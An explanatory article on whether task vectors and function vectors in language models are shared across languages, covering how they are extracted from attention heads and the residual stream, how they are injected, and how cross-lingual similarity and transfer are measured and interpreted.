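# Whether task vectors in language models are shared across languages

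## What is a task vector, and what would it mean for languages to share one?

A task vector is a list of numbers, read from a language model's internal state while it runs, that represents the task the model is carrying out. For example, a prompt might pair English words with their opposites (hot, cold; big, small) and end with an unpaired word, such as "clean". A capable model continues with "dirty", although the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. Given the French prompt "chaud, froid; grand, petit; propre", the model should likewise continue with "sale". Researchers can read a vector for giving opposites from the model's internal state on each prompt. The model may form the same vector for both prompts or a separate one for each language.

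*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) both described such vectors. Neither study was designed to compare languages. Experiments that do so came later, mostly in 2026.

### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A French answer such as "doux" may therefore appear in the results only as its first token, "dou".

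All the models in these studies are transformers, and a transformer is a stack of layers. GPT-J, the smallest model that Todd and colleagues used, has 28 of them, and the largest version of Llama 2 has 80. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, for which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream. It starts out as a representation of the token itself. Each layer then reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

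$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a block that processes each position separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. In the antonym prompt, a head can add information about the earlier words "cold" and "small" to the residual stream of the last token. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, or 448 in total.

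Since the layers only add to the residual stream, a researcher can use a similar method, called injection, which means adding a vector to the stream at a chosen layer while the model runs and seeing how the answer changes.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is doing a task from examples in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". Each worked pair is a demonstration, and the word that still lacks an answer is the query. A zero-shot prompt has a query but no demonstrations. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each prompt, and they include the task vector.

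The term "task vector" has two meanings. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for a model's weights after extra training on a task minus its weights before, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused the term for activations. The vectors that researchers compare between English and French prompts are activations.

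Hendel and colleagues describe in-context learning as two steps. From the demonstrations $S$ the earlier layers compute a vector $\theta = A(S)$, and the later layers apply to the query $x$ whatever rule $\theta$ stands for:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, A(S))$$

where $T$ is the whole model running on the whole prompt. To test this they took the demonstrations away and kept only the vector. The models retained about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with the full prompt, while with neither demonstrations nor vector they reached only 10 to 20 per cent. Todd and colleagues built theirs, the function vector, by summing the mean outputs of a few attention heads that they had picked for their causal effect on such tasks (ten heads in GPT-J). Injecting it raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy on six simple tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when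 it has ten demonstrations. The gain varies with the kind of task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a rise from 12.5 to 82.6 per cent for linguistic tasks, and from 8.6 to 62.1 per cent for translation.

So a single vector can largely replace the demonstrations, at least when the task is simple and the answer is short. Hendel and colleagues used only one-token answers.

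### Reasons to expect either result

In this notation the question about languages is whether $A(S_{\text{English}})$ equals $A(S_{\text{French}})$ when both sets of demonstrations show the same task.

One reason to doubt that languages share a task vector is that Todd and colleagues found that the important heads attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations. Those answers are "cold" and "small" in the English prompt and "froid" and "petit" in the French one, so the vector could easily pick up their language. They also found that function vectors often encode the vocabulary the answers come from, which for French opposites is French, although that vocabulary is not enough to rebuild the vector. A body of work on concepts and grammar points the other way. For example, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models process equivalent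 inputs through shared internal representations and turn to a particular language only in the final layers. Task vectors have most of their effect well before those layers.

### Three senses of "shared"

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, wrote down the strictest condition. A network represents a concept invariantly if

$$E(t(x)) = E(x) \quad \text{for every } t$$

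where $E$ is the network's encoding, $x$ is an input that expresses the concept, and $t$ is any change that preserves its meaning, a change of language included. No measured vector will satisfy this exactly. When Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task from different demonstrations, the vectors for one task formed a cluster, and a cluster still has some width. Any workable notion of sharing has to be looser than equality, and the experiments loosen it in three ways.

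The vectors may point in the same direction. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

The same attention heads may produce the task vectors in both languages. To test this, researchers rank the heads in each language by how much each one helps the model reach the right answer, then count how many heads appear near the top of both lists.

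Sharing could also mean that a task vector from one language works in place of one from another. To test this, a researcher makes a vector from French demonstrations, injects it into an English prompt and checks whether the model now does the task.

It is tempting to treat these as three measurements of one thing, but they can come apart, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose that each antonym vector is the sum of a task part, which is identical in both languages, and a language part, which is not:

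$$v_{\text{en}} = t + l_{\text{en}}, \qquad v_{\text{fr}} = t + l_{\text{fr}}$$

Suppose the two vectors share a task part of length 1, each also has its own language part of length $r$, and all three parts are perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity of the vectors is then $1/(1 + r^2)$. With $r = 1$ the similarity is only 0.5, but either vector could replace the other if later layers did not use the language part, because both contain the complete task part. With $r = 0.3$ the similarity is 0.92, but the small language part might still determine whether the model answers "cold" or "froid". Real activations may not separate into perpendicular parts like this.

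In one experiment, the test of heads and the test of effects gave different results. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, recorded the outputs of heads in Llama 3.1 70B on French prompts and put them into English prompts whose demonstrations they had scrambled, then did the reverse. In both directions, four of the five heads with the largest effect were among those that made up the function vectors. By the test of heads, English and French therefore share most of the mechanism.

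The vectors from those heads did not have the same effect, though. In one of their examples the query is "salty", and the prompt mixes English antonyms with translations from English into French. The function vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French antonym prompts raised "su" and "dou" instead, by 31 and 27 points, and these are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for sweet. Both vectors called up an opposite of salty, but each in the language of its own demonstrations. The same heads had written something different in each case, which is quite possible, since a head's output depends on what it reads. (The translations in the prompt had already brought French into play, so the example does not show that a French vector would switch a purely English prompt into French.)

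Some experiments fix one of these matters in advance and so cannot test it. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, chose their heads once, on a simple task unrelated to emotion, and used them for all five languages. Their vectors can be compared for direction and effect, but the experiment cannot show whether selecting heads separately for each language would have produced the same set.

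### Which language, exactly?

The salty example also shows that "the language" of an experiment can mean three things. The extraction language is the language of the demonstrations a vector is taken from. The application language is the language of the prompt the researcher injects it into. The answer language is the language the model is supposed to reply in. If a researcher takes a vector from French antonyms and injects it into a prompt that ends with the English word "hot", the extraction language is French and the application language is English, but the answer language is still undecided, because "cold" and "froid" are both opposites of "hot". An experimenter who counts only "cold" as correct will score "froid" as a failure of the task, even though the model did the task in another language.

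The three main studies of 2026 vary different items on this list. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, study the translation of single words, always from English, so a demonstration pairs an English word with, for instance, its French equivalent. Xue and colleagues have models name the emotions in sentences, while Opiełka and colleagues use seven relations between words, including antonymy.

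| Study | Task | Extraction language | Application language | Answer language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laiyk and colleagues | Word translation | English words with French, German or Spanish answers | English only | Ten languages |
| Xue and colleagues | Emotion classification | Varies: English, German, Chinese, Spanish, Russian | Varies: the same five | English labels in the printed examples |
| Opiełka and colleagues | Relations such as antonymy | Varies: English, French or Spanish | English, with one further test in Spanish | That of the query, with a translation as the rival answer |

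A good result in one row does not imply a good result in the next. If an emotion vector made from Chinese sentences works on Russian ones, it works across a change in the language of the text. But the model answers with an English label in both cases, so the result doesn't show whether the vector would work with a different set of answers. The translation study keeps the input in English and changes the language of the answers, so success means that a vector made with French answers also helps the model produce Hindi or Japanese ones. The antonym prompts change both, because a French demonstration has a French question and a French answer. This makes the test harder, and when the English and French vectors differ, it is also harder to tell which change was responsible.

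### Why the answer matters

Much of what researchers know about how language models work internally comes from English. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain in *How do large language models handle multilingualism* that earlier work on attention and fact storage centred on English alone. Elhage and colleagues hope that reverse-engineering models will explain present safety problems and help anticipate those of future models. An explanation that holds only for English prompts would leave much of a multilingual model's use unexamined.

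How well an English finding applies to other languages depends on the sense in which the vectors are shared. If English and French share only the attention heads, a researcher who has studied the English case knows which heads to examine in French, but not what they will find there. If the vectors also have the same effect, an intervention developed on English prompts has a fair chance of working on French prompts too. Good performance in English doesn't guarantee either kind of sharing. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, starts from the observation that a model can answer a multi-step factual question in English but fail on the same question in another language. This leaves open whether the model lacks the facts or can't retrieve them in that language.

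Sharing would also help in practice, because making a task vector takes worked examples and many languages have few of them. Xue and colleagues see the main use of transferable vectors as extracting them in languages with plentiful labelled text and injecting them where such text is scarce. The best source language may not be English, the obvious choice. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) examines a related practice, in which the demonstrations stay in the prompt in one language and the query is in another. Performance correlates with how similarly the model represents the same sentences in the two languages, and far more strongly than with the linguistic similarity of the languages, although the strength of the correlation varies with the task and the model. If task vectors behave the same way, the right source language for a given target would depend on the particular model and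 would have to be found by measurement.

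## How is a task vector extracted from a model's activations?

Both original methods read the task vector at the last token of a prompt, because the model predicts its answer from that position. In "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the last token is the final arrow, where attention heads have gathered information about the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues take the whole residual stream at that position from one layer, while Todd and colleagues take only what a few attention heads add to the residual stream there.

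### Overwriting the state of the last token

Simply copying the final arrow's state would cause a problem. The arrow can attend to the query as well as to the demonstrations, so its state might already contain part of the answer "Yellow". Hendel and colleagues therefore replace the query with a dummy, such as "Plum", before they record the state. (They also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query, but this gave poor results.)

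The later layers could also look back at the demonstrations and work out the answer from them directly, without any task vector. To rule this out, the researchers run the model again on a prompt that contains only the real query and an arrow, "Corn →". When the model reaches layer $L$, they overwrite the arrow's state with the recorded one:

$$h_L := \theta$$

The arrow's original state at that layer is entirely lost, but attention heads in later layers can still read the word "Corn" from its own position.

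The method leaves one thing to choose, the layer $L$, and the researchers chose it by trying different layers on a separate set of queries. They tested seven models (three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J) on 18 tasks, which covered letters and lists, translation, grammar and word relations, and factual knowledge. The best layer was always an intermediate one. These are some of the accuracies for LLaMA 7B, in per cent:

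| Task | Query alone | Query and task vector | Query and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 7 | 78 | 76 |
| English to French | 4 | 78 | 88 |
| Spanish to English | 21 | 68 | 92 |
| Antonyms | 33 | 74 | 70 |
| Country to capital | 28 | 82 | 80 |
| Present to past tense | 2 | 74 | 92 |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 4 | 52 | 53 |
| Lower to upper case | 0 | 60 | 100 |

From English to Spanish, the vector does as well as the demonstrations, while from Spanish to English it loses about a quarter of their accuracy. Pythia 2.8B shows the opposite pattern. Its vector reaches only 26 per cent accuracy into Spanish, compared with 76 per cent for demonstrations, but into English it reaches 76 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for demonstrations. The answer language therefore affects how well a vector works, but which language works better depends on the model.

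In a further experiment, the researchers left the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and injected the vector of another. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. With demonstrations of the next letter and a vector for upper case, it produced the upper-case letter 77 per cent of the time. So the vector mostly determines the output even when the prompt contains demonstrations of a different task.

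### Choosing the heads

Todd and colleagues first averaged the last-token state over many antonym prompts. When they added this average to GPT-J's residual stream at layer 12, on prompts without demonstrations, the model produced the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time. To find a representation with a stronger effect, they looked among the attention heads, since only these move information between token positions.

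For each task $t$ they first took 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, keeping to prompts that the model answers correctly. They recorded the output of every head at the last token and averaged it over the prompts:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Here $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$, and $P_t$ is the set of prompts. The prompts use different words for the same task, so averaging should cancel much of what is specific to particular words. If all the prompts are in French, though, averaging will not remove what is specific to French.

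Next they made 25 scrambled prompts for each task by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" might stand next to "small" and "big" next to "dirty". The model can no longer infer the task reliably from such a prompt $\tilde p$. They ran the model on it twice, once normally and once with the output of a single head replaced by that head's mean from the intact prompts. This replacement is an example of activation patching. The head's indirect effect is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

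$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. The average indirect effect is the mean of this quantity over the scrambled prompts of each task, $\tilde P_t$, and then over the whole set of tasks $\mathcal T$:

$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal T}\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\ \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)\Big)$$

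The heads with the highest average form a set $\mathcal A$. The function vector is the sum of their mean outputs on the intact prompts, and injection adds it to the residual stream at the last token:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

The heads in the sum come from different layers, but the whole vector is inserted at a single layer. This is reasonable because neighbouring layers represent information similarly.

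### An example with invented numbers

Imagine a model with three attention heads, A, B and C, and a residual stream of only two numbers. On two scrambled antonym prompts it gives the right answer probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20. Patching in the mean output of head A raises these to 0.40 and 0.44. The indirect effects are 0.30 and 0.24, and their mean is 0.27. Suppose that repeating this for the other heads, and for a second task, naming capitals, gives these results (all invented):

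| Head | Mean effect on antonyms | Mean effect on capitals | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If $\mathcal A$ contains two heads, A and B, with mean outputs of $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$ on intact antonym prompts, the function vector for antonyms is the sum of those outputs, $(2, 3)$. If the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt is $(5, -1)$, injection adds the function vector to it, giving $(7, 2)$. The method of Hendel and colleagues would instead replace $(5, -1)$ with a recorded state.

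The function vector for capitals uses the same two heads but takes their mean outputs on prompts about capitals. So two tasks can have the same heads but different vectors, as English and French antonyms did in the "salty" example.

### How well function vectors work

Todd and colleagues built more than 40 tasks and reported their main results as averages over six: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals. They injected at about a third of the model's depth. The accuracies are in per cent and, as in the GPT-J result already given, count only queries that the model gets right with ten demonstrations:

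| Model | Heads used | Layer | Scrambled prompts, without and with the vector | Zero-shot prompts, without and with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 9 of 28 | 39.1 → 90.8 | 5.5 → 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 of 2,816 | 15 of 44 | 32.5 → 90.7 | 6.7 → 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 26 of 80 | 52.3 → 96.5 | 8.2 → 83.8 |

The vector brought zero-shot accuracy on 34 further tasks to 46.1 per cent in GPT-J and 74.2 per cent in Llama 2 70B. Scrambled prompts are an easier test than zero-shot prompts because they still show the format and the kind of answer expected.

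Adding the average of the whole residual stream, as in the first antonym experiment, reached 79.5 per cent accuracy on GPT-J's scrambled prompts but only 9.5 per cent on its zero-shot ones. This shows that selecting heads removes much of what interferes when a vector is added. The result doesn't test the method of Hendel and colleagues, who overwrite the state instead of adding to it.

The vectors also work in prompts that look quite different from the ones they came from. When the prompt was the opening of an ordinary sentence, *The word "x", means*, the antonym vector raised GPT-J's rate of producing the right antonym from 1.5 to 55.2 per cent. The English-to-French vector reached 51.2 per cent with the same wording. With this vector added, the model completed an English sentence about a synonym for "link" with "lien" and then continued in French. An English-to-Spanish vector also produced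 sentences that drifted into Spanish. The translation vectors therefore push the model towards writing in the answer language as well as translating one word. The effect may be stronger here than it would be with a single injection, because the researchers added the vector at every new token in these tests.

### The same heads for many tasks

No head has a large effect by itself. The head with the highest average indirect effect raises the right answer's probability by about 5.3 percentage points in GPT-J and 3.7 in Llama 2 70B. The influential heads are mostly in the middle layers, and Todd and colleagues found that the set is "fairly consistent across tasks".

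Three of the ten attention heads used for GPT-J are also induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Several of the others attend to the answers in the demonstrations but do not behave like induction heads on random repeated text, so they must do more than copy.

All of the tasks used to select the heads have English input, although a few have French, German or Spanish answers. Many tasks use the same heads, so if these also matter for French prompts, part of the reason may be that they serve in-context learning in general. An overlap between English and French antonym heads is therefore more informative when compared with the overlap between two different tasks in English.

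### Information about the possible answers

A function vector has the same number of entries as the residual stream, so Todd and colleagues could pass it to the model's output step and see which words it made most likely. The vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". The one for plurals gave plural nouns, and the one for the past tense gave verbs such as "received" and "changed". The antonym vector's top words were more abstract, and included "lesser", "counterpart" and "wrong". The translation vectors gave mostly meaningless fragments rather than lists of French or Spanish words. Their output therefore doesn't identify the answer language, although the vectors clearly affect it.

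To test whether the vocabulary explains the effect, the researchers constructed new vectors that produced the same word probabilities as the originals. On zero-shot antonyms, the original vectors scored 48.2 per cent. New vectors that matched only the top 100 words scored 4.8 per cent, and those that matched all of the roughly 50,000 words scored 39.6. For English to French, the fully matched vectors did nearly as well as the originals (42.0 against 44.7 per cent), but for capitals they scored only 29.0 against 83.2. So the vectors usually contain something besides a preference for certain words, and the amount varies a lot with the task.

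A further argument concerns opposites. Suppose that an antonym vector worked by shifting the representation of a word to that of its opposite. Then a single shift $v$ would have to satisfy both

$$\text{big} + v = \text{small} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{small} + v = \text{big}$$

Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so the shift would do nothing. But the actual vector produces opposites in both directions, so it must trigger further computation in later layers. This fits the finding that injection has almost no effect in the last layers, where little computation remains.

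Function vectors can sometimes be added and subtracted to combine parts of different tasks. For lists of countries, one such combination adds the vector for "capital of the first item" to the one for "copy the last item" and subtracts the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when given ten demonstrations. The same method failed for translating the last word into French, with 6 per cent accuracy compared with 45 per cent from demonstrations.

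### Choices that change the result

Different studies can apply "the" function-vector method and still make vectors that are hard to compare, because the recipe leaves several settings open.

The simplest choice in extracting a task vector is how many attention heads to include. Todd and colleagues used ten for GPT-J because the gain from adding heads levelled off at about ten for most tasks, although some kept improving. For larger models, they increased the number roughly in proportion to the model's total number of heads. Using too few heads loses part of the task, while using many may include heads that carry other properties of the prompt, such as the language of its answers.

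The researcher can select heads once for all tasks or separately for each. In the invented example, averaging over both tasks selects A and B, but selecting for capitals alone gives A and C. A fixed set makes vectors easy to compare, because any difference between them comes from what the heads write. Separate selection may give each task a stronger vector, but two vectors can then differ just because they use different heads. The researcher can likewise select heads once for all languages or separately for each. The selection criterion can also vary. For example, concept vectors use heads that represent a relation similarly across prompt formats, regardless of the heads' causal effect.

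The extracted vector depends on the choice of prompts as well as the choice of attention heads. Han and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found that the quality of a model's task encoding predicts how well it does the task from demonstrations. A vector extracted from Swahili prompts, for example, may be weak simply because the model has not understood the task in Swahili. Using only prompts that the model answers correctly reduces this problem, but may leave few prompts to average in a language the model handles badly.

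Todd and colleagues inject the vector at a layer a fixed fraction of the way through the model, while others search for the best layer. In Llama 2 70B the vector's effect drops sharply after layer 48 of 80, so injecting a good vector later than that can make it look useless. If the best layer differs between two languages, using a fixed layer will understate how well their vectors transfer.

Length is easy to overlook. The injection formula above adds the function vector as it is, and its length depends on how many heads went into the sum. The residual stream's length also differs between layers. An alternative is to scale the vector to the stream:

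$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert h_\ell \rVert}{\lVert v_t \rVert}\,v_t$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the length of a vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. In the invented example the stream $(5, -1)$ has length $\sqrt{26}$ and the vector $(2, 3)$ has length $\sqrt{13}$. With $\alpha = 1$ the injected vector becomes about $(2.8, 4.2)$, which is 1.4 times as long as before and points the same way. Without scaling, a French vector might outperform a Chinese one just because it is longer. Cosine similarity wouldn't reveal this, since it ignores length.

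A researcher can also add each head's output at that head's own layer, instead of adding the sum of all the outputs at a single layer. When Todd and colleagues tried this in GPT-J, the zero-shot results were about the same for most tasks, better for the past-tense task and worse for English-to-French translation.

A task vector can also be trained instead of extracted. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (ICLR 2026) trains a vector directly to make the model perform the task. The trained vectors are more accurate than extracted ones and work at arbitrary layers and positions. But a vector that makes the model perform a task may not match what the model forms when it reads demonstrations, so extracted vectors are more direct evidence of whether a model represents a task alike in two languages.

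### The vector appears just before the answer

Both methods rely on the assumption that the last token is the right place to extract a task vector. Li, Campbell and colleagues tested this in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) on three sizes of Gemma 3, and repeated the main experiments on three sizes of Qwen3. Their prompts put "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer. They extracted states at the colon just before the answer, as Hendel and colleagues did, and also at the other format tokens: the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A".

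Only the state at the final colon reliably made the model do the task in a prompt without demonstrations. States at the other tokens had almost no effect for most tasks. However, a linear classifier trained on the states at any one of these tokens identified which of 14 tasks the prompt showed with almost perfect accuracy. Accuracy stayed high among tasks that share a vocabulary, so the classifier was not relying on vocabulary alone.

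A state can therefore identify a task without being able to make the model perform it. The two are not fully separate, because moving the state from the colon after "Q" to the final colon partly restored the task. Even so, if English and French antonym prompts have similar states at some early token, the model may recognise the task in both languages without forming the same vector to perform it. A classifier that works in both languages would leave the same uncertainty.

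For 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors extracted at the final colon improved as the number of demonstrations in the prompt rose from 0 to 32. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. Even with 32 demonstrations, the vectors for these two tasks recovered less than half of the full prompt's accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which one state at one layer may not hold.

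Longer answers were also a problem, because when a prompt called for several different operations on successive words, the vector at the colon usually covered only the first. The model formed representations of the later operations at the commas between answers. The antonym task also gave distinguishable vectors when it stood alone and when it was the first step of a longer task, although the model's first answer is the same in both cases. So we should expect some distance between two vectors when the context changes, even if the language stays the same.

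All of this depends on intervening at a single token and a single layer, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Intervening in several places might recover the counting tasks.

### Tasks that run in both directions

Single vectors do particularly badly on what *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* calls bijection tasks. A bijection pairs each member of one set with exactly one member of another, as lower-case letters pair with capitals. The task mixes both directions in one prompt, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the answer is "d". The model has to infer the direction from the query.

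In the paper's version of June 2025, task vectors gave Llama 13B an average accuracy of 50.7 per cent on such tasks without demonstrations, against 85.2 per cent on linguistic tasks. Results for Llama 7B show where the loss occurs (in per cent, with ten demonstrations for the full prompt):

| Pairs | Forwards, vector | Backwards, vector | Mixed, vector | Mixed, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
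| Lower and upper case | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
| English and French | 84 | 70 | 35 | 54 |
| English and Spanish | 88 | 75 | 43 | 64 |
| Present and past tense | 91 | 96 | 33 | 52 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 73 | 83 |

With the letters, the vector led the model to the right letter but left it unable to choose the case.

The paper's explanation is that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration that blends the original ones. In the simplified transformer it analyzes, where attention is linear, the model uses demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ to estimate a matrix $W$ that turns inputs into answers. In the simplest case, the estimate is proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. With several demonstrations, this sum can represent a rich mapping. With only one blended pair $(\bar x, \bar y)$, it reduces to $\bar y \bar x^\top$, which has rank one, meaning it sends every input to a multiple of the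 same vector, $\bar y$.

For a bijection, $W$ must turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$. If $W$ has rank one, $x$ and $y$ lie on the same line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $Wx = cx$, so $Wy = c\,Wx = c^2x$. Since $Wy = x$, $c^2 = 1$ and $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$. A rank-one mapping can therefore copy its input or reverse its sign, but it can't swap two unrelated items.

In Llama 7B, the vector still worked for copying, at 98 per cent, and largely worked for antonyms. The antonym result would fit the second exception if the model represents opposites as roughly each other's negatives, but that is an assumption, and real transformers are not linear. The full prompt also does much worse on most of the mixed tasks, so the limits of a single vector explain only part of the low scores. The letter-case task gives the clearest evidence of those limits, because the full prompt is perfect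 on it and the vector is close to chance. The ICLR 2026 version keeps the central idea but drops "linear combination" from its name and describes task vectors as representative demonstrations.

Translation in both directions is the case most relevant to whether task vectors are shared across languages. A vector for it would have to represent the relation between English and French words without fixing the answer language, which depends on the query. In Llama 7B, the English-French vector reached 84 per cent accuracy when every answer was French and 70 per cent when every answer was English, but only 35 per cent when the answer language varied with the query.

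## What do similarity and transfer scores prove?

A high cosine similarity between the English and French vectors for a task doesn't by itself prove that the model represents the task in nearly the same way in both languages. The vectors all come from the last token of prompts with the same layout, so they may have a lot in common that has nothing to do with the task. Suppose the English and French antonym vectors have a similarity of 0.95, where the maximum is 1. The vector for naming capitals might have nearly as high a similarity to an antonym vector.

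### Similarity needs a baseline

For two vectors $u$ and $v$, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

where $u \cdot v$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Imagine that every task vector is the sum of three perpendicular parts:

$$v = c + t + l$$

The part $c$ is the same for all prompts of that format, $t$ depends on the task, and $l$ depends on the language. Their squared lengths are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so the whole vector has length 1. Suppose also that the task parts of different tasks are perpendicular to one another, and that the language parts of different languages are too. Perpendicular parts add nothing to $u \cdot v$, so the similarity of two vectors is the total squared length of the parts they share.

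| Pair of vectors | Parts in common | Similarity | Similarity without $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, two languages | $c$ and $t$ | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Two tasks, one language | $c$ and $l$ | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Two tasks, two languages | $c$ | 0.80 | 0 |

Subtracting $c$ leaves vectors with a squared length of 0.20, so the figures in the last column are 0.15/0.20, 0.05/0.20 and 0. The score of 0.95 is much less impressive than it sounds, because two different tasks score 0.85.

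Random directions make a poor baseline for similarity, because almost any two vectors from the same place in a model will be more similar than two random directions. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, of zero.

In a real model, researchers have to estimate $c$, for example by averaging all the vectors in the study. If the study has few tasks, this average also contains a good deal of the task and language parts. With only two tasks in two languages, subtracting the average gives a similarity of 0.5 for the same task in different languages and −0.5 for different tasks in one language, instead of 0.75 and 0.25. The same-task similarity is still higher, but centred similarities from studies of different sizes are not directly comparable.

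A different-task baseline is easy to add. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors extracted from lists of words that illustrate a concept, and finds that vectors for the same concept were more similar than vectors for different concepts, even though the lists shared no tokens. This comparison supports a claim about concepts, which same-concept similarity alone could not do.

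### Representational similarity analysis

With dozens of prompts, there are too many pairs to inspect one by one. Representational similarity analysis, a method from cognitive neuroscience, reduces them to a single score. The researcher computes the similarity of every pair of prompts, writes down the similarities expected if only the task mattered, and measures how well the two patterns agree.

Take four prompts, in this order: English antonyms, French antonyms, English capitals, French capitals. With the numbers from the worked example, the similarity matrix $S$ and the task matrix $D$ are

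$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.95 & 0.85 & 0.80 \\ 0.95 & 1 & 0.80 & 0.85 \\ 0.85 & 0.80 & 1 & 0.95 \\ 0.80 & 0.85 & 0.95 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$D$ has a 1 where two prompts show the same task and a 0 elsewhere. Both matrices are symmetric and have only ones on the diagonal, so only the six entries below the diagonal count. Reading them row by row gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85, 0.95 from $S$ and 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 from $D$. The next step replaces the values with their ranks, giving tied values the average of their ranks:

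$$S: 5.5,\ 3.5,\ 1.5,\ 1.5,\ 3.5,\ 5.5 \qquad D: 5.5,\ 2.5,\ 2.5,\ 2.5,\ 2.5,\ 5.5$$

The correlation of these ranks, Spearman's $\rho$, is 0.87. The same similarities have a correlation of exactly 0 with a second matrix, which has ones for pairs of prompts in the same language.

The common part $c$ doesn't affect the score here because the method uses ranks. Removing $c$ changes the similarities from 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80 to 0.75, 0.25 and 0, but their order stays the same, so the score is still 0.87. The drawback of ranks is that they discard the size of the differences. The zero for language doesn't mean that the vectors contain no language information. Prompts in the same language are still slightly more similar than prompts that differ in both language and task (0.85 against 0.80), but the task has a larger effect, so pairs with the same task rank highest.

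Four prompts are also far too few for a reliable result. Researchers use a permutation test to estimate how often a score would arise by chance. They shuffle the prompts' task labels many times and recompute the score each time. Four prompts can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so the correct division would score highest a third of the time even if the similarities were random.

Opiełka and colleagues apply the method to each attention head separately. They record a head's output on every prompt, then score the head by correlating the similarity matrix of those outputs with the one for concepts (their word for relations such as antonymy). They take their concept vectors from the heads with the highest scores. In their 2025 paper, they also compared each head's matrix with ones for other attributes of the prompt, including its language, so a head can have both a concept score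 and a language score from the same outputs.

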